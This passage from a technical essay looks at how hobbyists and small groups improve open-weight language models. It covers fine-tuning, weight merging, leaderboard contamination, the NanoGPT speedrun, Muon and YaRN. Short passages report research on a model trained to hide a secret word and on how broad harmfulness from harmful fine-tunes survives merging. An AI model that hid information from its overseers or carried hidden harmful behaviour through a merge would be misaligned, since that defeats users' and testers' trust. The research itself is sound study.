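| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, fine-tuning only | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with forced extra reasoning | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tune of Qwen, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On the AIME, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15 out of 30. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the 1,000 selected ones, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better. Only about 54 percent of the selected solutions were correct. The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from them. It seems to have learned to work through a problem at length using mathematics it already knew, which would explain why so few examples were enough.

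To get the last two AIME problems, Muennighoff and colleagues made the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to finish, their software added the word "Wait", and the model continued, sometimes correcting a mistake. They presented this as a simple way to improve answers with more computation. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) disputes that interpretation. It attributes most or all of the rise in scores with added computation to the opposite procedure, cutting the model's reasoning short, which lowers the scores at the low-computation end. The criticism seems fair, but it doesn't affect the larger gain from fine-tuning alone.

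s1 was a university project, though a well-equipped hobbyist could have done the training. It also shows how quickly companies can overtake such work. DeepSeek published its own fine-tune of the same Qwen base in the same month, with 800 times as many examples and a much higher AIME score. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which is the same size and scored 76.6 in Prime Intellect's later tests.

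Fine-tuning has more room to improve models on specialized tasks. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, a paper from September 2026, describes adapting a small Mistral model to predict what proteins do from their sequences, using methods that run on a single ordinary graphics card. Work like this can make open-weight models more useful in a particular field without changing how far they trail closed models overall.

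### What the gains are worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements like these. Suppose a model that took C FLOP to train performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model that took C′ FLOP. The "compute-equivalent gain" is then

C′ / C

The techniques studied included fine-tuning, better prompts and programs that choose among several answers. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools with about 0.1 percent as much compute as its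 original training. It beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much compute to train, on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge.

These returns are impressive, but even a small percentage of the computation in a large training run can be a lot for a hobbyist. One percent of Kimi K2.5's estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about as much as INTELLECT-1's entire pre-training used. A single H100 could supply 0.01 percent in 17 days, but Kimi K2.5 wouldn't fit in its memory.

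The gains also apply mainly to particular tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on tests of instruction-following but gave no gain on many other tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers instead of running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also don't know how the gains change as models grow, or how large they would be when combined.

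The bigger problem for hobbyists is that these figures compare an improved model with an unimproved one. As Prime Intellect found with QwQ-32B, companies now do much of the post-training before release, so anyone who fine-tunes a model afterward starts from a much higher level. Closed laboratories can also use any published technique, and may get more from it, because some techniques work only on sufficiently large models.

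Schultheis and Alistarh's tests with grade-school math problems show how much the gain from fine-tuning depends on the base model. With five worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's score from less than 14 percent to at least 34 percent, but it raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba had already trained on a lot of mathematics, only from 84.1 to 84.5 percent. Without worked examples, the same Qwen model rose from 14.0 to 80.4 percent. Someone who ran only that last test could calculate a huge compute-equivalent gain, even though the fine-tuning had mostly brought out an ability that five examples in the prompt could bring out without any training.

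## Combining fine-tuned models by merging their weights

In his 2023 memo, Luke Sernau expected hobbyists' improvements to a model to add up. The most direct way to do this is model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one without ordinary further training. The merged model is normally the same size as each of the originals and runs at the same speed. Someone who likes one fine-tune for its mathematics and another for its Japanese can download both and merge them on a computer with no graphics card.

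### Why an average of two models can work

The simplest merge of N models is a plain average of their weights:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

Merging usually fails for models that started from different random weights. The units inside a network have no natural order, so the seventh unit in a layer might respond to dates in one model and to French words in another. Averaging the two gives a unit that does neither job well. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that a layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings, and two separate training runs are unlikely to end up with the same one. Researchers have methods for matching up the units first, but hobbyists normally avoid the problem by merging only models fine-tuned from the same base. Their units mostly still match because fine-tuning changes the weights so little.

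Another way to picture this is as a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that models trained from the same pre-trained weights stay in the same basin of this landscape. A point halfway between two of them is then likely to be low as well. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse the average of two such models can be:

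loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L measures how sharply the loss landscape can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models' weights. Merging models that are twice as far apart can lose four times as much performance.

The average can also be better than any of the models in it. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings to recognize objects in photographs. The best single version was right 80.4 percent of the time, and the average of all 72 was right 80.0 percent of the time. They also made a "greedy soup", which scored 81.0 percent. They started with the best version and tried adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's accuracy on a separate set of images didn't fall. On five harder sets of images, including sketches, the greedy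 soup scored 50.8 percent and the best single version 47.8.

### Task vectors and conflicting changes

All 72 of those models had learned the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, calculated a "task vector" for each model, which is its fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, and added the vectors to the base:

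τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

The number λ scales the changes, and setting it to 1/N gives the plain average. In tests on eight image tasks, adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy, and adding all eight kept 91.2 percent. Vectors for different tasks tended to be nearly perpendicular, so the skills interfered only a little with each other.

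Ilharco and colleagues also tried something close to what hobbyists do, adding task vectors from 427 compatible Hugging Face models, one at a time, to their own text classifiers. Using the best one for each of four tasks raised the average score slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

A tiny model with three weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose one person fine-tunes it for mathematics and another for Japanese:

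| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change for mathematics | +0.40 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Change for Japanese | −0.02 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Plain average of the changes | +0.19 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| Changes after TIES | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Averaging roughly halves the important changes to the first two weights, because the other model barely changed them. The third weight has to increase for mathematics but decrease for Japanese, so averaging leaves it almost where it was, which works for neither skill.

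*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) deals with this in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. In the example, keeping two of the three changes in each vector removes the +0.02 and the −0.02. It then chooses a direction for each weight by adding up the remaining changes. For the third weight, +0.30 and −0.20 add up to +0.10, so the direction is up. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes that go in the chosen direction. This keeps the full change for mathematics, but Japanese loses one of its two important changes. On real models, Yadav and colleagues usually kept the largest 20 percent of changes, which preserved nearly all of a single model's performance.

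In tests on the language model T5-large, without any tuning of the merge settings, plain averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.5 and TIES 74.4. Separate models fine-tuned for each task averaged 88.8, and one model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. TIES lost less performance than the other two merging methods, but it still scored 13.7 points below joint training.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), a method from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets a random share p of each model's weight changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of +0.001 has a 10 percent chance of becoming +0.01 and otherwise becomes zero, so its expected value is still +0.001. A layer adds up thousands of such changes, so the random errors largely cancel. When two models each lose 90 percent of their changes, both still change the same weight in only about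 1 percent of cases, so there are few direct conflicts.

DARE could often remove 90 percent of a fine-tune's changes with little effect on its performance. But this worked only when the changes were small, usually below 0.002, so it can fail for models that share only a distant ancestor. WizardCoder, a programming model, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, which Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens. When Yu and colleagues treated Llama 2 as WizardCoder's base and dropped just 10 percent of the changes, its score on a programming test fell from 63.4 to zero.

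The more elaborate methods aren't reliably better either. Yu and colleagues merged a general chatbot with a mathematics model that had scored 64.2 on grade-school problems. The merged model scored 66.3 with task arithmetic, but only 15.8 with TIES, or 36.2 when TIES was combined with DARE.

### What happens with more models

Most early experiments merged two or three small models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of specialist versions of Google's PaLM 2. The models had 1 to 64 billion parameters, and each merge combined two to eight of them. The specialists had learned tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and judging whether a review was positive.

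Merging worked much better when the specialists were made from a model that could already follow instructions. At 8 billion parameters, two-way merges of these specialists kept 91 percent of the specialists' performance and eight-way merges kept 86 percent, compared with 66 and 39 percent for specialists made from the raw model. Larger models also merged better, and at 64 billion parameters all four merging methods gave similar results. On types of task that none of the specialists had trained for, merges of more than six large specialists beat a single model trained on all the specialists' data. This is the best evidence that merging can do more than save effort, although these were fairly simple language tasks.

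Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how quickly the benefit runs out. They trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, then tested 10,866 merges. With k specialists, the average loss closely followed

loss ≈ floor + A / (k + b)

where b is small and larger models have a lower floor. The reason is much the same as in an opinion poll. Each task vector contains a useful common part and an individual part that is partly noise, and the variance of an average of k vectors shrinks as 1/k. If b is zero, five specialists achieve 80 percent of the possible improvement over one, ten achieve 90 percent, and a thousand achieve 99.9 percent. Wang and colleagues never merged more than nine, but the formula gives little reason to hope that a huge crowd of contributors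 would produce a much better average. More contributors would mainly provide more models to choose from.

One team made all of those specialists with a consistent recipe. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested the messier case that hobbyists face. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they took 12 fine-tunes that other people had published and merged random selections of them. They ran 16 standard tests. The individual fine-tunes scored on average 1.1 points lower than their base models, and fewer than half scored higher than their base.

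Merging all 12 fine-tunes with task arithmetic gave an average gain of 1.0 point over the base models. For three of the four families, the merge also beat the best single fine-tune. So a set of mostly disappointing models did contain some improvements that added up. But TIES gained only 0.1 points, and two newer methods lowered scores by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Their designers intended them for models specialized in clearly separate tasks, while public fine-tunes overlap and conflict in less orderly ways.

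### Letting a search choose the recipe

Hobbyists usually merge with MergeKit, a free toolkit that includes all the methods above. They have to choose which models to merge, how much of each to use and how many changes to drop, often by guesswork. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automated these choices. Its program tried a group of settings, measured how well each merged model did, and generated new settings near the successful ones. It repeated this for 1,000 trials.

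They merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B. The program chose settings using 1,069 Japanese math problems, and the final test used another 250. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese model | 9.6 |
| Better of the two mathematics models | 30.0 |
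| Merge with standard TIES settings | 4.4 |
| Merge with standard DARE and TIES settings | 35.2 |
| Best result from fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0 |
| The same merge with extra layers from the Japanese model | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 |

This is an impressive result for a 7-billion-parameter model. Models with 70 billion parameters, including two made for Japanese, scored 18 or less. But merging was particularly likely to help here, because the test required both Japanese and mathematics, and one of the merged models was strong in Japanese while the others were strong in mathematics.

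The search would suit volunteers well. A thousand trials on 1,069 problems is about 1.07 million answers. If each is 300 tokens long, generating them takes

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 300 × (1.07 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about a tenth of what CrowdGPT needs to train its small model on the usual amount of text. Volunteers could test different settings independently and would need to send back only the scores.

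MergeKit also supports "frankenmerging", which stacks layers from different models instead of averaging their weights. This can join models with different bases, but a layer then receives signals unlike those it learned to process. In Akiba and colleagues' test, a standard frankenmerge got none of the problems right. Their search over layers produced a working model by rescaling the signals between layers. However, it gained much less than their search over weights.

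### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hobbyists competed publicly on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on every submitted open model and ranked the models by average score. By early 2024, enthusiasts' merges filled many of the top places. Yu and colleagues entered two merges of their own, and on January 28, 2024, one ranked first among models with 7 billion parameters.

The margins were tiny. That winning merge averaged 75.49, compared with 75.29 for WestSeverus-7B, one of the models it was made from. The leaderboard used six tests, some with only around a thousand questions, so the average has a standard error of very roughly half a point. A gain of 0.2 could easily be luck, especially when many people were submitting merges and the highest scores attracted attention.

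Some models had also been trained on test questions. According to *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, two popular fine-tuning datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests. Many high-scoring 7-billion-parameter models had been trained on these datasets or descended from models that had. Users also suspected that Marcoroni-7B-v3, a common ingredient in merges, had been trained on the grade-school math problems. It was removed from Hugging Face, but the many merges descended from it remained. WildMarcoroni-7B, the other ingredient in Yu and colleagues' winner, may have been one of them, judging by its name.

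Merging made contamination harder to trace because someone could make a contaminated model without handling the test data. It also favored contaminated models, because people looked for high-scoring models to merge and memorizing test answers raised a model's score.

By default, the leaderboard hid merges along with models it had flagged or deleted. The user gate369, whose merges often ranked highly, complained in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that this made all merges look suspect. The complaint was reasonable, since combining models isn't cheating.

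In 2024, Hugging Face introduced a second version of its leaderboard with harder tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the old tests and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. The new top two were chat models from Alibaba (72 billion parameters) and Meta (70 billion). In March 2025, burtenshaw described the leaderboard in a Hugging Face post as "completed, retired, dead" and recommended others, starting with one in which people vote on models' answers.

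Nobody seems to have measured how much of the merges' success was real. Hitit and colleagues' experiment is a useful guide because it used many of the same tests and also merged publicly available models. It suggests that merging itself added about a point. The rest of the merges' lead over ordinary fine-tunes probably came from contamination, choosing the luckiest of many attempts, and the fine-tuning that people did before and after merging. The 59-place moves don't settle how much of the success was real, because harder tests would change the rankings even without contamination.

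Merges of image models were a clearer success. Akiba and colleagues note that for some time the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were merges made by enthusiasts. People judged these models by looking at their images, so leaked test data couldn't make a bad merge seem good.

### Merging inside laboratories

Companies also merge models, which limits how much merging can help hobbyists catch up. *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams at the Canadian company Cohere built specialist models in different areas, which the company then merged into one model that kept most of each specialist's ability. Yadav and colleagues' 2024 study lists Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as other models developed using merging. A company can give all its teams the same base model and plan their training so that the results merge well, while hobbyists have to use whatever strangers have uploaded.

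Developers also average versions of a single model saved at different points in training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six versions of its base model, saved about 1.6 billion tokens of training apart, with more weight given to the later ones. The average was consistently better than any of the six. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same idea and notes that independent researchers have trouble testing it on large models because companies rarely release versions from partway through training.

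Volunteer projects could use this technique too. *WSM* (2025) shows mathematically that averaging saved versions of a model has a similar effect to shrinking the updates toward the end of training, so developers can keep the updates large and average afterward. Pluralis-8B's training stopped before the updates had become small, so averaging its last few saved versions might recover some of the improvement it missed, with very little extra computation.

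### Does merging create new abilities?

The Japanese math model solved problems that all of its source models got wrong, so in one sense it had a new ability. But the source models already had the two skills it combined, Japanese and math. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested an ability that neither source model had much of.

The experiment used LoRA adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter had trained on simple classification questions, a second on questions about the other model's instructions, and a third on both kinds. None had trained on the test task, which was to discover a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. The adapter trained on both kinds of questions succeeded 23.7 percent of the time, while neither of the others exceeded 9.5 percent. Merging the two adapters that had each trained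 on one kind of question, using several methods and many settings, raised the success rate to 12.6 percent at most.

Better settings wouldn't have helped, because any weighted sum of two task vectors lies in the plane that contains them both. The closest point in that plane captured only 37 percent of the squared length of the jointly trained adapter's task vector. Adding back the missing part restored the ability smoothly, but that part was useless on its own. Training on both kinds of questions together had moved the weights in directions that training on either kind alone had not.

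The experiment tested only one unusual skill and used only small adapters, but its result fits the other evidence well. Merging mostly recombines what the original models have already learned and averages out some of their errors. This can be valuable to people who need two skills at once, such as mathematics in Japanese. But merging doesn't add knowledge or reasoning that none of the original models learned, so it seems unlikely to bring the best open-weight models much closer to the closed ones.

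Models trained with reinforcement learning might merge better than models trained on examples, but studies from 2026 disagree. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that they do, whichever merging method is used. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), every standard method lowered the grade-school math scores of two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. The same methods improved two models trained on examples, but those models had started with low scores and had more room to improve. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) merged two specialists into one model that matched a model trained on both sets of tasks. Most researchers can't make this comparison because they merge other people's models and have no jointly trained one. However, both specialists had practiced the same kind of agent task at two levels of difficulty,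 which is much easier to combine than Japanese and mathematics.

Merging can also pass on bad behavior. Zhou and Rodolà merged two models, one trained to give harmful medical advice and the other harmful financial advice. This training had also made both models broadly harmful on unrelated questions. An equal mix kept more than 90 percent of this broad harmfulness. Mixing in a harmless model removed it, but the narrow harm faded more slowly as the harmless model's share grew. In one case, with a 40 percent share, 10 percent of the broad harmfulness remained, compared with 37 percent of the bad medical advice. A hobbyist who tested such a merge with general questions could easily think it was safe.

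### Building models together by merging

People have also designed projects around merging from the start. In Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, each participant takes a copy of a partly trained language model and continues pre-training it on a different kind of text, such as legal documents or computer code, without communicating with the others. At the end, they either average the weights or keep all the copies and combine their predictions. Averaging produces one model of the original size. Combining predictions usually preserves more of what each copy learned, but requires running several models at once.

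ColD Fusion, also from 2022, merges models repeatedly. A central site publishes a model, contributors download it and fine-tune it on their own data, and the site averages the weights they send back. The average becomes the starting point for the next round. Contributors never share their data, and each can choose a different task. The aim is a better base model for everyone to fine-tune later.

These schemes closely resemble DiLoCo, in which nodes also train separately between exchanges. DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient is the old weights minus the new ones, so it is a task vector with the sign reversed. Merging once at the end is therefore like running DiLoCo without momentum for a single round that lasts the entire training run. ColD Fusion falls between merging once and DiLoCo.

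Because contributors synchronize so rarely, communication is almost no longer a problem. An 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which a typical home connection can upload in about 36 minutes. With LoRA, the upload might take seconds. Contributors can also work whenever they like, and nobody has to wait for a slow machine.

The drawback is that contributors can't build on one another's progress between merges, and their models drift apart. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that one merge can work quite well, but long pre-training moves them much further. Yu and colleagues found changes of around 0.03 after continued pre-training, 15 times the usual limit for fine-tuning. The possible harm from averaging grows with the square of the distance. Careful settings can help. The Japanese model in Akiba and colleagues' merge had trained on an extra 100 billion tokens, and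 the settings they found by search handled this by keeping more of its changes. But participants who want to pre-train a model from random weights can't each do it alone and average the results at the end.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) keeps most of the weights separate instead of averaging them. Each participant trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the shared model. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the organizers can later combine them into one mixture-of-experts model, even though the participants never trained together. Keeping the experts separate prevents conflicting changes from canceling out and lets a participant have their expert removed later.

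Keeping every expert makes the model larger. Suppose the shared model has 8 billion parameters, 5 billion of them in the blocks that participants copy and train. Each participant adds another 5 billion, so 20 participants bring the total to 108 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the model would fill nine 24 GB gaming cards, so most participants couldn't run it at home without compressing it heavily.

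## Training methods discovered by amateurs and small groups

Finding a better training method takes far less hardware than training a strong model. David Wu's improvements to KataGo helped as much as a fiftyfold increase in computing power would have, and a method that works in a tiny language model might also work in an enormous one. People outside the large laboratories have found several methods that companies now use. But many of these people are professional researchers or students using data-center chips, so "small groups" usually describes them better than "hobbyists".

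### The contest to train a small GPT-2

In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published code that trained a copy of the company's smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes on eight H100s. The machine learning researcher Keller Jordan turned this into a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use the same hardware and try to reach the same loss (3.28 on a set of web text) in less time.

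Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from February 2025, lists only a few rules, and entrants can change anything the rules don't cover. They can't change the training or test text, or use certain compiler settings that make compilation very slow. The loss varies slightly from run to run, so they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the average is 3.28 or lower.

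| Date | Record (minutes) | A change that contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's original code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and position encoding |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| October 14, 2024 | 15.2 | Several known improvements to the architecture |
| November 2024 | 5.0 | FlexAttention, a faster attention library |
| January 2025 | 3.0 | Short attention spans in some layers |
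| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Learned vectors for pairs of tokens |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | Removing repeated information from attention |

By February 2025, the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens of text, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's version. The record then barely improved until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

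METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Techniques that entrants imported unchanged from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques they adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors account for the full 31-fold speedup, apart from rounding. So the contest has mostly been an effective way to find out which published ideas work together. But entrants invented more as they ran out of ideas to borrow. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, while a third of the later records relied on an idea invented in the contest.

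One of these later inventions gives pairs of neighboring tokens their own learned vectors. It accounted for most of the 5.6 seconds that ClassicLarry cut from the record time in January (*New Record*, 2026). METR traces the idea partly to recent work by DeepSeek, so contestants also borrow from laboratories.

Three Yale students brought the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, as they describe in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They tried dozens of ideas, most of which failed. The one that worked builds on a published observation about attention, the part of a model that lets each token collect information from earlier ones. A token also collects information from itself, which the model already has. The students subtract some of this repetition:

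y_new = y − tanh(α)(y · v)v

Here y is the output of one attention unit, v is the token's own contribution scaled to length one, and α is a number the model learns separately for each of 36 units. With this change, they could cut training from 1,440 to 1,410 steps. On the shorter schedule, the old program averaged a loss of 3.283 over ten runs, which was too high, while the new one averaged 3.279.

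Trying such ideas is cheap. Eight H100s cost about $24 an hour at the prices Karpathy has used, so a run cost about $10 when Jordan introduced Muon and about 54 cents in May 2026, not counting the time to compile the program. A hobbyist could also test ideas at home, but more slowly. Judging by rated speed, one RTX 4090 would need a little over an hour for the May 2026 run, although some of the code works only on data-center chips.

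### Muon

AdamW adjusts each weight according to that weight's own history. Muon instead treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjusts them together. A gradient matrix is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest, so an ordinary update mostly changes the layer in those few. Muon makes the update about equally strong in every direction. In slightly simplified form, it calculates

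M_new = μM + G = USVᵀ

W_new = W − ηUVᵀ

where G is the gradient, M is the momentum, W is the weight matrix and η sets the step size. The matrices U and V contain the directions of the update and S contains their strengths, so leaving out S makes all the strengths equal to one.

Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon approximates UVᵀ by scaling the momentum matrix down, calling the result X, and repeating this step five times:

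X_new = 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

This method uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do very quickly. Each step changes every strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. Over five steps, a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. A strength of 0.5, initially 50 times as large, ends at 0.77. The results aren't exactly 1, but Jordan found this hardly matters.

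Muon shortened the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and refinements a week later brought it to 22.3. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, credit the method with a 1.35-fold speedup. Muon also stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which cuts training memory for the matrices it handles from about 16 bytes per parameter to 12. A 24 GB gaming card could therefore train a model of nearly 2 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

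The idea drew on earlier research by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had suggested this kind of approximation while studying Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Jordan had worked out other details in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. The speedrun gave him a cheap, public test that skeptics could repeat.

Moonshot AI then adapted Muon for large models. The entries of Muon's update, UVᵀ, get smaller as the matrix grows. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, their typical size is 1/√max(A, B), or about 0.016 when both are 4,096. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical size 0.2 for every matrix. This is close to the size of an AdamW update, so developers can keep the settings they tuned for AdamW. The machine learning library PyTorch offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

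When Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, attention scores sometimes grew so large that they risked destabilizing training. The company's software therefore shrank the responsible weights whenever a score passed a limit. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5. Muon went from a contest on one server to one of the largest open-weight models in about nine months, but a company with many chips and engineers made it scale.

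### Longer contexts, from forum posts to YaRN

The first LLaMA models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. They keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention unit by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = position × b^(−2i/d)

where i numbers the pairs from zero, d is usually 128 and b is 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian per token, while the last turns by only 14 degrees over all 2,048 tokens. At position 5,000, the slow pairs reach angles that the model never met in training, and its predictions fall apart.

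In June 2023, a hobbyist called kaiokendev showed that dividing every position by four fits 8,192 tokens into the familiar range, after a little fine-tuning. Researchers at Meta published the same idea that month. Its weakness is that it also slows the fast pairs, which help the model tell neighboring words apart. Soon afterward, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed changing b instead:

b_new = b × s^(d/(d − 2))

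For a context s = 4 times as long, b rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The first pair then turns as fast as before, the last turns at exactly a quarter of its original speed, and the others fall in between. The change worked fairly well without any training, and people could try it within minutes.

Bloc97 was the username of Bowen Peng. He and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who had posted a further refinement on Reddit as emozilla, published YaRN with two colleagues later that summer. YaRN leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slowest ones fully and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also makes attention slightly more selective. According to the paper, YaRN needed a tenth as many fine-tuning tokens as earlier methods. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V3 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2, and OpenAI used it for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

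This is probably the best example of amateurs improving the strongest open-weight models, because they found the idea with almost no resources and companies adopted it with little change. It is harder to judge how much time it saved those companies, since Meta had found the simpler version independently and a laboratory might well have found the rest within months. Peng and Quesnelle soon stopped being amateurs and went on to develop DeMo, one of the methods for training over slow connections, at Nous Research.

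### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp in March 2023, about two weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. It runs language models on ordinary computers, even without a graphics card, and much of its success comes from quantization. In one of its basic formats, each block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scale, and every weight is a 4-bit integer multiplied by that scale. The storage per weight is

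(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits

so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.9 GB instead of 14 GB at 16 bits. The model also writes faster, because the computer has to read fewer bytes from memory for each token. Volunteers later added formats that spend more bits on the parts of a model that suffer most from rounding.

llama.cpp greatly increased the number of people who could use open-weight models at home, and many of the repackaged models on Hugging Face are in its format. But quantization makes a finished model smaller, and usually slightly worse. Companies now release some models with 4-bit weights themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a similar scheme with 8-bit scales, but that format came from a standard that chip and software companies had agreed on. The evidence that llama.cpp changed how laboratories train is therefore much weaker than for Muon or YaRN.

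### AI agents that run the experiments

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI coding agent run training experiments on its own. The agent edits the training code, trains a model for five minutes on one graphics card and keeps the change if the loss falls. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. *Autoresearch* (swyx, 2026) reports that in a longer test on Karpathy's nanochat project, an agent made about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, the helpful changes cut the time to train a model at GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

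Karpathy told his followers that many agents should work on the code at once, as a research community does (Fortune, 2026). The startup Hyperspace tried this almost immediately. Its chief executive, Varun Mathur, reported that 35 agents on its network ran 333 experiments in one night and passed successful changes to each other. When one agent found a better way to set the initial weights, 23 others adopted it within hours. This demonstrates sharing well, but the agents had rediscovered a textbook method, Kaiming initialization, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015.

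Autoresearch results are also hard to pool because a fast graphics card gets through more training in five minutes than a slow one, so the best settings differ between machines. Volunteers could avoid this by measuring runs in training steps instead of minutes. One track of the speedrun already does this and lets entrants change only the optimizer, its schedule and a few related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of experiments on that track in the spring. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 runs on idle H200s and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Later in the year, the company gave agents based on 18 different models a baseline program that needed 3,290 steps and cut them off from the internet. People had by then claimed a record of 2,600. The results are in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous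 AI Research*:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |

Most of the models found similar ideas. The best ones experimented more carefully, rerunning experiments with borderline results and retesting ideas that had failed before the program changed. Only a year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had found that models struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints.

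Claude Fable 5's run took 8.7 days on eight H200s, or about 1,700 chip-hours. That is roughly 10,000 hours on an RTX 4090, which a hundred volunteers could supply in a little over four days if the agent could keep all their cards busy. Someone would also have to pay for the agent. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 could serve as the agent, but few people can run one that large at home.

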